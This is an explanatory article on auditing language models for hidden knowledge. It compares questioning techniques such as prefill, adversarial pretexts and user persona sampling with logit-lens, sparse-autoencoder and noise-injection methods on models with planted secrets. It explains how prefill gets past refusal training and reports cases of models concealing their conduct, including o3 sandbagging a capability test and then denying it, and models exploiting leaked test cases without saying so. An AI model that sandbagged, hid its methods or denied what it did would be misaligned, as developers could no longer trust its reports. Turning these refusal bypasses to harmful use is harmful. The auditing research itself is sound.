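# Eliciting secret knowledge from language models: questioning compared with the logit lens and sparse autoencoders

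## What it means for a language model to keep a secret

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) describe secret elicitation as discovering knowledge that a model has and uses but does not state by default. They built several models to study it. One gives advice that fits a female user, although the users' questions never state a gender. For example, it was trained to answer a question about the right daily iron intake for "someone with my characteristics" with 18 mg, because menstruation raises the need for iron. A similar model for male users learned to answer 8 mg. Yet when a user asks the first model, "just between us", what their gender is, it answers that it has no information about that and cannot determine it from the conversation.

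That denial reads exactly like an honest one. The researchers started from Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google with 9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). When the original Gemma says that it has no information about the user's gender, the statement is true, and it scores about as well as guessing on questions whose right answer depends on gender. If "I am a female" is added before each question, the original Gemma has the fact, scores far better and has not been trained to hide it. The fine-tuned model scores about as well as the original does with that sentence, but it talks about gender as the original does without it. The wording of a denial therefore cannot show whether a model lacks a piece of knowledge or uses it while denying that it has it. Only the model's behaviour on other questions, or something inside it, can show that.

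Here, a model "knows" a fact if its answers depend on that fact in roughly the way they would if someone had stated it. A model can keep a secret without awareness or any wish to deceive. It also keeps a secret if it uses a fact but doesn't mention it by default, even if it never denies the fact.

Some models that were not built as test cases have denied or failed to disclose what they did, and Cywiński and colleagues cite two examples reported in 2025. Bronson Schoen and colleagues documented a case in which o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, deliberately underperformed on a fictional test of dangerous capabilities and then denied it when asked. Yanda Chen and colleagues found models that exploited information they weren't meant to have, such as leaked test cases for a programming problem, without disclosing it. In both examples, the models concealed facts about their own conduct, and a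 developer who relied on their accounts would have misjudged their abilities or their work.

### The 2021 problem and its narrower successor

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) raised this question before these models existed, in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC). They imagined an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors. One part of the system predicts what the camera will show after a given sequence of actions, and the system carries out sequences whose predicted footage looks good to people. In some of those sequences, a thief tampers with the camera. A predictor that gets the footage right must in some sense have worked out that the tampering happens, even though the footage shows the diamond safe on its pedestal. The obvious way to get the system to report the tampering is to train it on questions about simple cases, where people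 know the truth, and hope that it stays honest in hard ones. But this training can't distinguish a "direct translator", which reports what the predictor has worked out, from a "human simulator", which reports what a person watching the footage would believe, because their answers differ only in cases that people can't check.

ARC described the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. Secret elicitation mostly avoids this difficulty. People already have words for a secret such as the user's gender, and the researchers know the right answer because they planted it. The narrower problem that remains from ARC's 2021 report is eliciting knowledge that a model uses but does not state. An earlier 2025 paper by Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, cited the ARC report and reduced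 its problem to a single hidden word, which the model hints at but never states. This problem is much easier than the original, but researchers can see when a method fails on it, whereas the 2021 report proceeds by thought experiment and counterexample.

### Where a secret could sit in a model

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to them:

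$$h_{l+1} = h_l + f_l(h_l)$$

Here $h_l$ is the vector at one token position when it reaches layer $l$, and $f_l$ is what that layer computes. The formula leaves out that layers also use the vectors at earlier positions. This vector, which every layer reads from and adds to, is called the residual stream. After the last layer, one more matrix converts it into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and the program draws the next token from those probabilities.

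A model's activations are the numbers it computes while processing a particular text, and the residual stream is the part of them that matters most for what follows. Its weights are the parameters set by training, which stay the same from one text to the next. The difference matters when looking for a secret. Whatever the gender model learned about its users is always in its weights, but its activations need to carry that knowledge only while the model processes a text that requires it, and perhaps only at some of the tokens.

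To plant a secret, researchers fine-tune an existing model, which means that they continue its training on a small set of chosen examples. Cywiński and colleagues did this with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a technique that leaves the original weights alone and learns a compact correction to them. If $W$ is one of the model's weight matrices, the adapted model uses

$$W' = W + BA$$

up to a constant scaling factor, where $B$ is tall and narrow and $A$ is short and wide. For the gender model the researchers chose a rank of 16, so $B$ has 16 columns and $A$ has 16 rows. On a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, to take a round example, that comes to about 131,000 new numbers beside 16.8 million old ones. The correction is also removable. Take the adapter off and the original model is back, which gives the experimenter a matching model that never learned the secret.

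### Why researchers plant the secret themselves

A model organism is a model that researchers have deliberately trained to show a known flaw or secret, so that they can test whether detection methods find it. In *Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2023), researchers at Anthropic argued that a model very good at deception will evade the methods meant to detect it. They therefore proposed starting with models designed to be deceptive. In the talk *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*, Evan Hubinger compared this to mouse studies, in which scientists create an example of a disease in the laboratory to understand it.

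If a detection tool finds nothing odd in a commercial model, either the model hides nothing or the tool missed something, and no one can tell which without independent knowledge of the model. A model organism has a planted secret, so finding nothing means the tool failed. False positives also need a check, because a tool that flags "female" in the gender model may do the same in any model. Cywiński and colleagues therefore also ran their activation-reading tools on the original models, which had no planted secret.

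The drawback is a loss of realism. The scale in the 2023 proposal runs from behaviour that a model shows only after explicit training or prompting to behaviour that emerges despite training designed to prevent it. The gender model is at the bottom of this scale. Experiments on it can show whether a method finds this kind of secret, but not how often ordinary training produces secrets or what those would look like inside the model.

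The auditor is the person or model that tries to find the secret. In an auditing game, the auditor has to find out what someone planted in a model, and the organisers score the answer against the truth. The rules differ so much between games that their scores can rarely be compared directly. For example, an auditor who only has to choose between "male" and "female" is right half the time by guessing, while one who has to describe an unknown behaviour from scratch would almost never guess correctly.

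Games also differ in what the auditor can access. A black-box method uses only the text that goes into a model and the text that comes out. Cywiński and colleagues include methods that an ordinary chat window does not offer, such as having the model finish a half-written message from the user. A white-box method reads or changes the model's activations or weights. When Cywiński and colleagues wrote in 2025, outside auditors who examined models before release generally had only black-box access, despite calls to give them more. How much this restriction limits them depends on how much reading activations reveals beyond what questioning does.

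### Two expectations

Cywiński and colleagues built their white-box methods on the premise that a model must represent its secret internally in order to act on it. In their paper on hidden words, they reasoned that a model that gives coherent hints to a word should have some representation of that word. The same reasoning applies to the gender model, whose advice about iron changes with the gender it learned. Because the model computes its advice from its activations, something in them must differ between the female and male versions when they answer the iron question, and a tool that reads activations should be able to find it.

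The final inference looks shaky, because a difference can exist that no available tool can detect. The model may not have learned a single fact such as "the user is female". Separate habits, one for questions about iron and another for questions about choosing clothes, could produce much the same advice. Cywiński and colleagues raise a similar possibility when they warn that secrets which arise more organically may have a more distributed representation than theirs. Timing is also a problem, because a model can refuse a question about gender without using what it learned, and the activations during that refusal may contain very little to read.

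The opposing expectation is that an auditor can usually get a model to state any knowledge it can use. The same weights produce the advice and the denial, and on this view the model would reveal the secret if it hadn't learned to deny it from a limited set of examples. For the gender model, those examples included 150 refusals in which an assistant declines to answer a direct question about the user's gender. The denial may not carry over to a different situation, such as one where the model writes the user's lines.

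In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted hidden behaviours, such as flattery or opposition to AI regulation, in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. Before they were trained not to confess, copies that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it confessed on about 51% of test prompts, and copies that had learned it from sample conversations confessed on about 9%. The most effective training against confession cut these rates to about 2% and 1%.

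The figure of 9% can support either side. Asking failed about nine times out of ten, even before anyone had trained the model to hide its behaviour. But an auditor can ask more than once. Ten independent prompts would yield at least one confession about 61% of the time at a rate of 9%, and about 10% of the time at a rate of 1%, though real prompts are surely not independent. The auditor would still have to recognise the true confession among the model's other claims about itself. Sample conversations show a behaviour without naming it, so a model that confesses after training on them has to report something its training text never stated. Sheshadri and colleagues call even the 9% a surprising demonstration of introspection. Some of the models that did not confess may have been unable to, and if so, they would not confess even if their habit of denial were completely removed.

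The two expectations can both hold for the same secret, and then the practical dispute is over how much access to the activations helps. It should help most where training has suppressed the secret in every voice and situation an auditor can think of, and least where the model can refuse without using the secret. Both expectations can also fail. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) reports a game in which one team fine-tuned five models, some of which underperformed on purpose under certain conditions, and a second team tried to identify those models. The second team used black-box methods, model internals and further training, but could not identify them reliably. The black-box methods failed because the models convincingly imitated a weaker model. Linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on activations, were more promising, but naive versions were also vulnerable.

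## How the tools work: questioning a model and reading its activations

An auditor who suspects that a model is concealing something can question it or read its activations, the numbers it computes while it answers. Most of the tools come from other fields. Prefill and many-shot examples were first used to get past a model's refusals, and the logit lens and sparse autoencoders to study how a network arrives at its next word. Cywiński and colleagues adapted them to elicit secrets. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, their October 2025 benchmark, they tested the tools on models with three kinds of secret (the user's gender, a hidden word and an instruction encoded in the prompt) and gave each tool's output to an auditor as extra evidence. This output is often just a list of words or an odd reply, so the auditor still has to work out what it means.

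### Questioning the model

The black-box tools differ in what the auditor writes and in how much control over the text the interface has to allow.

| Tool | What the auditor supplies | What comes back | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct or adversarial question | A message that asks for the secret, plainly or under a pretext | The assistant's reply | Ordinary chat |
| Second model that guesses | Harmless requests, and then the replies to another model | The other model's guess | Ordinary chat |
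| Many-shot examples | A long series of invented dialogues in which an assistant gives secrets away, then the question | The assistant's reply | Ordinary chat that accepts long messages |
| High temperature | The question, with a setting that makes unlikely words likelier | More varied replies | An interface with a temperature setting |
| Prefill | The question and the first words of the reply | The rest of the reply | An interface that continues an unfinished assistant message |
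| User persona sampling | A conversation and, usually, the first words of the user's next message | The rest of the user's message | An interface that continues an unfinished user message |

Direct questions take the least effort to try, but a model trained to refuse them usually will. Adversarial questions add a pretext, such as falsely claiming to be a developer or announcing that the guessing game is over. Such an unusual request might fall outside the situations in which the model learned to refuse. Cywiński and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro, a more capable Google model, write such prompts for their earlier models with a hidden word. In the later benchmark, the researchers expected little from this approach because they had trained their models on similar prompts. An outside auditor wouldn't know which requests a developer had covered in training.

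The auditor doesn't always need a confession, because a second model can guess the secret from replies that hint at a word or give advice that fits one gender. Cywiński and colleagues used Gemma 3 12B, another open Google model, as the guesser. They doubted that this would work on a model that conceals an objective, since such a model has no reason to give hints. In the benchmark, the baseline is a small model's guess from a reply, and a tool counts as useful only if its output improves that guess.

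Many-shot examples exploit the tendency of language models to continue patterns in their prompts. Cywiński and colleagues wrote a prompt of about 8,000 tokens in which one user after another confides something and the assistant repeats it. It had little effect. They suggest this was because the examples were generic and because longer prompts of this kind work better, but Gemma 2 9B can read only about 8,000 tokens at once. Another of their models, made from Llama 3.3 70B, follows hidden instructions written in Base64, which encodes text as letters and digits. A prompt tailored to that model did better in early trials, but they left it out of the benchmark because an auditor who could write it would already know how the secret worked.

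Temperature is a number $T$ that changes how a program draws the next token from the model's scores $z_i$:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

At $T=1$ the probabilities stay as the model computed them, and a higher $T$ brings them closer together. Suppose a reply can open in only two ways, with an apology (99%) or with an answer (1%). At $T=2$ the odds fall from 99 to 1 to the square root of that, about 10 to 1, and the answer's share rises to about 9%. If the refusal depends on its first word, an auditor who draws enough replies will eventually get past it. But a higher $T$ also flattens the probabilities for every later word, so the text soon loses coherence. In the benchmark, high temperature helped slightly, mostly because less coherent replies sometimes revealed the secret by accident. The gender model sometimes included a gendered emoji, and the model with encoded instructions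 sometimes followed its instruction instead of answering the question.

### Why prefill works

With prefill, the auditor writes the start of the assistant's reply, such as a sentence that stops just before naming the user's gender, and the model continues it. A language model has no separate record of who wrote which words, so it treats the opening as the assistant's own text and computes the likeliest continuation.

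This gets past a refusal because safety training tends to act on the first few words of a reply. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared the chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, two open models that are now old, with the versions that had not yet received safety training. They gave both versions a harmful request $x$ and the first tokens of a harmful answer, $y_{<k}$, and measured how much their predictions for the next token differed:

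$$D_k = \sum_w p_{\text{chat}}(w \mid x, y_{<k}) \, \log \frac{p_{\text{chat}}(w \mid x, y_{<k})}{p_{\text{base}}(w \mid x, y_{<k})}$$

The difference, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, was large for the first few tokens and much smaller afterwards. Once a harmful answer had started, the trained model continued it much as the untrained one would.

They also ran the test in reverse, making the untrained versions begin with a phrase of refusal. Most of the harmful replies disappeared, because models learn from ordinary writing that text rarely fulfils a request after declining it. Training therefore only has to make the opening of a refusal likely, since the model already knows how to continue it.

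The usual training doesn't penalise the shortcut. Human-written example replies don't start to answer a harmful question and then refuse. Reinforcement learning trains the model on its own replies, and a model that always opens with an apology almost never produces a harmful opening, so training never corrects what would have followed it.

Qi and colleagues studied refusals of harmful requests, so applying their explanation to secrets is an inference, though the training data make it plausible. The published examples of refusals for the gender model and the hidden-word model mostly open with an apology or a statement that the assistant can't help, so these models could have learned the same shortcut. The explanation also predicts that prefill should fail on the hidden-word model, which learned from 300 conversations in which the assistant describes a word at length and never writes it. This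 training discourages the word at every position in a reply, and a forced opening doesn't change that. Cywiński and colleagues found that prefill worked much worse on this model than on the other two, and that it worked better when they asked for the word in another language. They concluded that training had suppressed the English word itself.

Prefill results are hard to interpret when the auditor doesn't know the answer in advance. If the opening leads up to a gender, any model will name one, including the original Gemma, which has nothing to reveal. One completion therefore proves little, and the auditor has to check whether the answer stays the same across many questions and openings, and whether the original model gives a different one. Accuracy also depends on the opening's wording. On a validation set for the gender models, ten openings with nearly the same meaning produced the right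 gender between 45% and 88% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers could pick the best opening because they knew the right answer. In a real audit, where nobody knows it, prefill's accuracy would probably be closer to that of the average opening than to that of the best.

In user persona sampling, the model writes the user's side of the conversation instead of the assistant's. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic had suggested that training a model to keep a secret mainly affects the assistant character and may not apply when the model writes someone else's lines. In the benchmark, the assistant declines to reveal the secret and says the user can surely guess it, and the model then writes the user's answer. For the gender models, the researchers tried every combination of ten such remarks and ten openings for the user's answer. The method suits these models because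 their secret is about the user, who would normally be the one to state it.

Chat models use special tokens to mark whose turn it is, and *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) offers some evidence that refusal depends on them. Its experiments inserted the tokens that normally open the assistant's turn into the middle of a reply and examined the activations there. Harmful and harmless replies were easy to tell apart at the inserted tokens and much harder at the last word the model had written. The separation also grew as the harmful text got longer. So a model that continues a harmful reply may still have the information that it should refuse, but mostly use it at the start of its own turn. If secrecy works the same way, a message in the user's voice avoids the point at which the model would normally decide to refuse. However, the experiments concerned harmful text, and secrecy may have been trained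 differently.

Developers can train a model to refuse even after it has begun a harmful reply. Qi and colleagues trained a model on examples that begin with harmful text and then turn back to a refusal, which often made it more resistant to prefill. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a staged training method with a similar effect. The paper reports how strongly training suppressed the tokens of unsafe replies at each position. Between the 20th and the 100th token, suppression across three models averaged 9.0 with the staged method and 3.3 with a standard one, and the staged method also made the models more resistant to prefill. Training a model to keep a secret in this way could make prefill less effective, and other training could do so by accident.

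### Which interfaces still allow prefill

Prefill was once an ordinary feature of commercial interfaces, and programmers used it to make a model answer in a fixed format. Anthropic's documentation still describes the feature, in which the reply continues directly from the last message in a request if that message belongs to the assistant. But it no longer works on the company's recent models. Anthropic removed it with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, according to its *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), and its documentation page *Errors* also lists Claude Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview as not supporting it. Prefilling a reply from any of these models returns an error. Prefill can also return an error with Claude Haiku 5.5, released on 7 October 2026.

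Other companies have kept the feature. DeepSeek lists it, still in beta, for both V4-Flash and V4-Pro, and DeepSeek's *Chat Prefix Completion (Beta)* explains that the user supplies the start of the assistant's message and the model completes it. Alibaba Cloud's *Specify prefix continuation (Partial mode)* gives instructions for the Chinese company's Qwen models. The evidence for OpenAI is weaker. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Can the API continue generation exactly after the last assistant message*, users reported that its interface always begins a new assistant message instead of continuing a supplied one.

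Temperature is similarly restricted. Anthropic rejects any non-default setting on Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. All the features above continue the assistant's message, not the user's, so none of them allows user persona sampling.

This affects outside auditors of closed models but not people who have a model's weights, who can assemble the text in any form, including an unfinished turn by either speaker. The public interface for several of Anthropic's recent models doesn't allow prefill, so an auditor would need a special arrangement with the company to use it. Being able to chat with a model therefore doesn't always give someone access to every black-box tool, although the usual distinction between black-box and white-box access suggests that it does.

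### The logit lens

A language model normally computes word probabilities once, after its last layer. The logit lens, which a blogger known as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the same calculation to the residual stream at an earlier layer:

$$p = \operatorname{softmax}\big(W_U \cdot \operatorname{norm}(h)\big)$$

Here $h$ is the activation at one layer and one token position. The function norm rescales it, as the model does before computing its output. The matrix $W_U$ has one row for each token in the vocabulary, and multiplying it by the rescaled activation gives each token a score. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising $e$ to each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results.

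An invented model has activations of three numbers and a vocabulary of four words. Its secret word is "gold", and partway through a hint, its activation at a middle layer is $h = (5, 7, 1)$. Gemma and Llama rescale an activation by dividing it by the square root of its mean square (they also multiply by learned constants, which this example sets to 1). The mean square is $(25+49+1)/3 = 25$, so dividing by its square root, 5, gives $(1, 1.4, 0.2)$. The score for "gold" is $1 \times 1 + 2 \times 1.4 + 0 \times 0.2 = 3.8$.

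| Word | Row of $W_U$ | Score at the middle layer | Probability at the middle layer | Probability at the last layer | Cosine similarity at the middle layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gold | (1, 2, 0) | 3.8 | 67% | 11% | 0.98 |
| silver | (1, 1, 0) | 2.4 | 17% | 9% | 0.98 |
| the | (2, 0, 1) | 2.2 | 14% | 80% | 0.57 |
| river | (−1, 1, 0) | 0.4 | 2% | under 1% | 0.16 |

The remaining layers add $(2, -6, 4)$ to the activation, which becomes $(7, 1, 5)$. The same calculation now gives "the" a probability of 80%, so the model most likely writes "the". The logit lens shows that "gold" was the leading candidate a few layers earlier, which a person reading only the harmless output would not see.

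Something like this happens in real models. In a model whose secret word was "smile", Cywiński and colleagues found that the word's probability peaked at roughly layers 30 to 37 of Gemma 2 9B. The peaks often fell on tokens that were easy to predict from the sentence, such as a comma or "the". To automate the search, they took layer 32 and averaged each word's probability over all positions $t$ in the reply $R$:

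$$\bar{p}(w) = \frac{1}{|R|} \sum_{t \in R} p_t(w)$$

They then removed every word the model had written, since it never writes its secret, and kept the remaining words with the highest averages.

The variant with token embeddings leaves out both the rescaling and the output matrix. An embedding is the vector that a model assigns to a token when it reads it, before the first layer. The variant compares this vector, $e_w$, with the activation by the cosine of the angle between them:

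$$\cos(h, e_w) = \frac{h \cdot e_w}{\lVert h \rVert \, \lVert e_w \rVert}$$

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The last column of the table shows the result if the embeddings equal the rows of $W_U$, as they do in models that use one matrix for both. "Gold" and "silver" tie because their vectors point in almost the same direction and the cosine does not depend on length. "Gold" scored four times as high as "silver" under the logit lens only because its row is longer.

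Cywiński and colleagues included the variant because it might show the concept present at a position, whereas the logit lens shows a prediction of the next word. An auditor may find these whole words easier to interpret. On the gender model, the variant sometimes returned words for both genders, which could mislead the auditor. Words for men and women occur in very similar contexts, so their vectors may well be close together, like those for "gold" and "silver" in the example.

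Both methods need only the model's own matrices and take little work. Both output single tokens, so they suit a secret such as "gold" better than an objective. If a model had learned to flatter its users, no single token would express that, and the auditor would have to infer it from tokens such as "great" or "praise". The logit lens also assumes that the middle layers represent information in a form the output matrix can decode. If a layer represents the secret in a different form, which later layers convert, the lens returns unrelated words.

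### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate small network that researchers train on a model's activations. It is meant to solve the problem that a single number in an activation rarely means anything by itself. The SAE rewrites the whole vector as a sum of a few directions out of many thousands, in the hope that each direction matches something a person can name. It works in two steps, an encoder and a decoder:

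$$a = \operatorname{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\, h + b_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}\, a + b_{\text{dec}}$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The vector $a$ has one entry per feature, which gives the feature's strength at that token, and most entries are zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction belonging to one feature, and $\hat{h}$ is the reconstruction. The basic version of training minimises

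$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j a_j$$

The first term rewards an accurate copy, the second penalises every active feature, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Other versions enforce sparsity in other ways, such as setting any feature below a threshold to zero.

The penalty can make an SAE leave out part of an activation, such as the $(5, 7, 1)$ from the previous example. Suppose that one feature, for precious metals, has the direction $(0.6, 0.8, 0)$. At a strength of 8.6 it reconstructs $(5.16, 6.88, 0)$, which leaves a squared error of 1.04, almost all of it in the third number. Adding a second feature with the direction $(0, 0, 1)$ at a strength of 1 would reduce the error by 1 but, with $\lambda = 2$, raise the penalty by 2. Training therefore favours leaving the second feature off, and the third number disappears from the reconstruction. Such a remainder usually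 matters little, but the training doesn't take into account what an auditor is looking for. If the secret were in the third number, the list of active features would not contain it.

Training produces directions without names. To name them, researchers can look up the passages of text on which a feature is strongest, list the tokens whose embeddings are closest to its direction, or have a language model read the passages and write a short description. Cywiński and colleagues used SAEs that others had trained on the original models. The SAEs for the Gemma models came from Gemma Scope, a public collection, and their feature descriptions came from Neuronpedia, a website that catalogues features. The SAE for the Llama model came from the company Goodfire. They gave the auditor either the written descriptions or the nearest tokens.

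They also had to decide which features to show. In the earlier paper on hidden words, Cywiński and colleagues simply took the features with the highest average strength over the reply, from an SAE with about 16,000. The strongest features are often very general ones that respond to a large part of all text, and the researchers suggested filtering them out. The benchmark did this with a score borrowed from TF-IDF, a method that search engines use to favour words that are frequent in one document and rare in others:

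$$r_f = \bar{a}_f \, \ln\frac{1}{d_f}$$

Here $r_f$ is the score of feature $f$, $\bar{a}_f$ is its average strength over the token positions under study, and $d_f$ is its density, the share of tokens in a large body of text on which it is active. A feature with an average strength of 12 and a density of 0.3 scores $12 \times \ln(1/0.3) \approx 14.4$. A second feature with an average strength of 6 and a density of 0.0005 scores $6 \times \ln(2000) \approx 45.6$, so it ranks above the first although it is half as strong.

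A rare feature isn't necessarily relevant, though. If the user asks about eye strain, a rare feature for eyesight will also score well. The auditor received 200 features for each question to the gender model, and the small models used as auditors struggled even to filter out those that only reflected the question, so the researchers had to split the task into several steps. They attribute the difficulty to the auditors' small size and expect that a person or a stronger model could do the filtering easily.

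SAEs take far more effort than the logit lens, and the benchmark shows where that effort helps. It helped a lot with the gender model, where an auditor given feature descriptions named the right gender about 87% of the time on direct questions, well ahead of every other activation-reading tool. For the hidden word, the SAE did no better than the tools that need no extra training. For the encoded instructions, the plain comparison with token embeddings clearly beat it. On ordinary requests to the model with encoded instructions, the auditor did slightly worse with feature descriptions than with the reply alone, but better with the nearest tokens. An auditor who didn't know what kind of secret to expect couldn't have known which form of output to trust.

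SAEs have another weakness that a better ranking can't fix. An SAE trained on the original model has features only for concepts that model represented often enough for the SAE to learn them. Gender and gold are common subjects, so the original Gemma had features for them before anyone planted a secret. But fine-tuning might create a new direction that the SAE has no feature for. The SAE would then represent it with the closest existing features, or lose it in the reconstruction error. Training a new SAE on the suspect model would address this, but it takes more compute and leaves the new features without descriptions. Activation oracles, which answer plain-language questions about activations, don't rely on a fixed list of features.

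### Adding noise

Fuzzing is a white-box method that reads nothing. The auditor adds random noise to the residual stream at one layer and lets the model continue:

$$h_l' = h_l + \epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

The auditor shifts each number in the activation by a separate random amount, drawn from a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, then reads the model's text output as before. The hope is that concealment is more fragile than the knowledge itself, so that noise disrupts it first. The model still refuses if $\sigma$ is too small and writes nonsense if it is too large, so Cywiński and colleagues tried many layers and noise levels for each model and kept the best.

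Even then, fuzzing achieved very little by itself. It may suit a different kind of concealment. Earlier work by Cameron Tice and colleagues applied noise to models that underperform on purpose. Such a model gained its ability in its original training, on an enormous amount of text, and learned to hide it later, so the hiding could well be more fragile than the ability. The gender model learned both the secret and its denial in the same short fine-tuning, so it isn't obvious why noise should damage the denial first.

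Cywiński and colleagues also combined noise with prefill. The combination initially looked promising on the hidden-word model, but noise made prefill less effective on the other two models. They concluded that the early result was probably specific to the hidden-word model.

### Choosing where to read

The logit lens, the comparison with embeddings and the SAE show only what is active at the layer and token positions that the auditor picks. The auditor has to choose because a model has dozens of layers and a conversation has hundreds or thousands of tokens.

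For the hidden-word model, Cywiński and colleagues read layer 32 at the special tokens that open the assistant's turn, because earlier work had found information about the assistant there. For the gender model, they read layer 23 at words such as "I" and "my" in the user's message, because they hypothesized that the model stores facts about the user at those words. For the model with encoded instructions, they read the encoded text at layer 50, the only layer with a public SAE.

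These sensible choices draw on knowledge of the secret. The researchers picked the two Gemma layers by testing which ones worked. An auditor who didn't know that the secret concerned the user would have no particular reason to read the word "my", and might skip a string of letters without knowing that it contained an instruction. The auditor could instead read every layer and position, but would then have to search a far longer list of words and features, nearly all of them irrelevant.

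Even at the right token position, the activations may not contain the secret, because a model can refuse to answer without using it. Asking the hidden-word model for a hint avoids this problem, since the model has to draw on the word to describe it. A question about iron intake would likewise make the gender model use its secret. However, the auditor already needs some idea of what the secret affects to choose such a question.

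## The first test: a model that hides one word

Cywiński and colleagues first compared questioning with activation reading in a May 2025 study of hidden words. They fine-tuned 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B, each with its own secret word, and called them Taboo models after the board game in which a player describes a word without saying it. The secret words, such as "smile", "gold" and "ship", are single tokens from a list of 1,000 common English nouns.

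### How a model learns a word it never sees

Gemini 2.5 Flash, another Google model, wrote the training conversations. In each one, an assistant gives hints for three to five turns while a user guesses wrongly or asks for another hint. Gemini's instructions named the word and required a particular kind of hint, such as a riddle or the word's etymology. The researchers then checked that the word and its variants did not appear in the conversation. In an example for "dance", the assistant describes something people do with their feet, often to music and on the floor at a wedding, and rejects the guesses "jump", "performance" and "movement". The researchers trained Gemma on these conversations without Gemini's instructions.

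Fine-tuning changes the weights so that the assistant's lines become more likely. The model could learn each hint separately, but a single change improves its predictions on all of them. If it represents dancing whenever the assistant writes a hint, then "feet", "music" and "wedding" all become more likely. The original Gemma already links these words to dancing, so training only has to make the model use the concept when the assistant writes a hint. Researchers use the term out-of-context reasoning for inferring a fact that no single training example states. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) describes models that infer facts this way from many documents, then state them or use them in quite different tasks.

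Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, looked for the change inside the model. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B on several tasks, one of which gives distances and directions from "City 12345" to known cities and leaves the model to work out which city it is. They then compared what a single-layer adapter added at different tokens, including tokens from an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. The additions nearly always lay along one direction $v$:

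$$\Delta_t \approx c_t\, v$$

Here $\Delta_t$ is what the adapter adds at token $t$, and $c_t$ is a number that sets its size. On most of the tasks, the model did as well or better when the researchers trained only a vector to add, without an adapter. They hypothesize that the original model already represents the concept and that fine-tuning finds a vector that pushes the activations towards that representation.

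For a model that had learned to make cautious choices, the logit lens turned the vector into words such as "cautious" and "lowering". For the other tasks, it produced no readable words. Wang and colleagues did not test Taboo models, but if those models learn their secret words in the same way, the logit lens might reveal some easily and others not at all.

The training also never rewards the exact word. Most hints for "ship" would fit "boat" almost as well, so a model could learn the concept without linking it to one specific word. The May study still counted only the exact word as correct.

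### Three ways to count a success

The researchers sent each Taboo model ten requests such as "Give me a hint!" and used its replies to test the logit lens, the SAE and the second model that guesses the word. They applied the logit lens and the SAE at layer 32. They used ten wordings of the direct question and four sets of ten adversarial prompts. The published figures for the adversarial prompts are averages over the four sets. For prefill, the researchers wrote ten openings such as "My secret word is" and tried each one after an empty user message, and again after three rounds of hints and a demand for the word.

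Let $c_{m,i}$ be 1 if attempt $i$ on model $m$ yields the right word and 0 if it does not. Then

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{200} \sum_{m=1}^{20} \sum_{i=1}^{10} c_{m,i} \qquad\qquad \text{Pass@10} = \frac{1}{20} \sum_{m=1}^{20} \max_i c_{m,i}$$

Accuracy is the share of all attempts that succeed, and Pass@10 is the share of models for which at least one of ten attempts succeeds. A tool that found every model's word once in ten tries would score 100% on Pass@10 and 10% on accuracy. Majority@10 is the share of models for which the most frequent of the ten guesses is correct. Cywiński and colleagues treat Pass@10 as the main measure because a person can often check a short list of candidates by hand.

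| Method (all on Gemma 2 9B) | Guesses per attempt | Pass@10 | Majority@10 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct questions | 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial prompts | 1 | 17.5% | 0% | 2.4% |
| Prefill, no game played | 1 | 15% | 0% | 2% |
| Prefill after three turns of hints | 1 | 70% | 60% | 57.5% |
| Second model guessing from hints | 1 | 95% | 80% | 54.5% |
| Logit lens | 1 | 35% | 25% | 16.5% |
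| SAE | 1 | 35% | 10% | 12% |
| Logit lens | 5 | 75% | 20% | 35% |
| SAE | 5 | 55% | 10% | 35% |

### Did both approaches work?

Cywiński and colleagues conclude in their abstract that black-box and white-box approaches are both effective at eliciting the word. In the discussion they make the stronger claim that interpretability tools can "reliably extract the secret word". That claim is hard to reconcile with the table, where the logit lens, with one guess per attempt, found the word in 7 of the 20 models and was right in about one attempt in six.

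The white-box tools beat the weaker black-box methods, though on Pass@10 the margin is small. Prefill without a game found the word in three models and the logit lens found it in seven, but with only 20 models that difference could easily be chance. The average for adversarial prompts also covers a wide range of results. Prompts that asked for the word as a dictionary headword or a technical term got it from six models, one fewer than the logit lens, while prompts that treated it as a variable stored in a program got it from one. Accuracy separates the methods more clearly, at 16.5% for the logit lens and 2% for prefill without a game.

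The two best methods are both black-box. A second model that read the hints named the word for 19 of the 20 models (95%), and prefill after play was right about three and a half times as often as the logit lens. Cywiński and colleagues give little weight to the 95% because they doubt that guessing from hints would work on a model concealing an objective. This is a sensible warning about harder secrets, but it also applies to their white-box results, since they read the activations while the model was composing those same hints and needed the word. The logit lens would also reveal less in a model that had no reason to hint.

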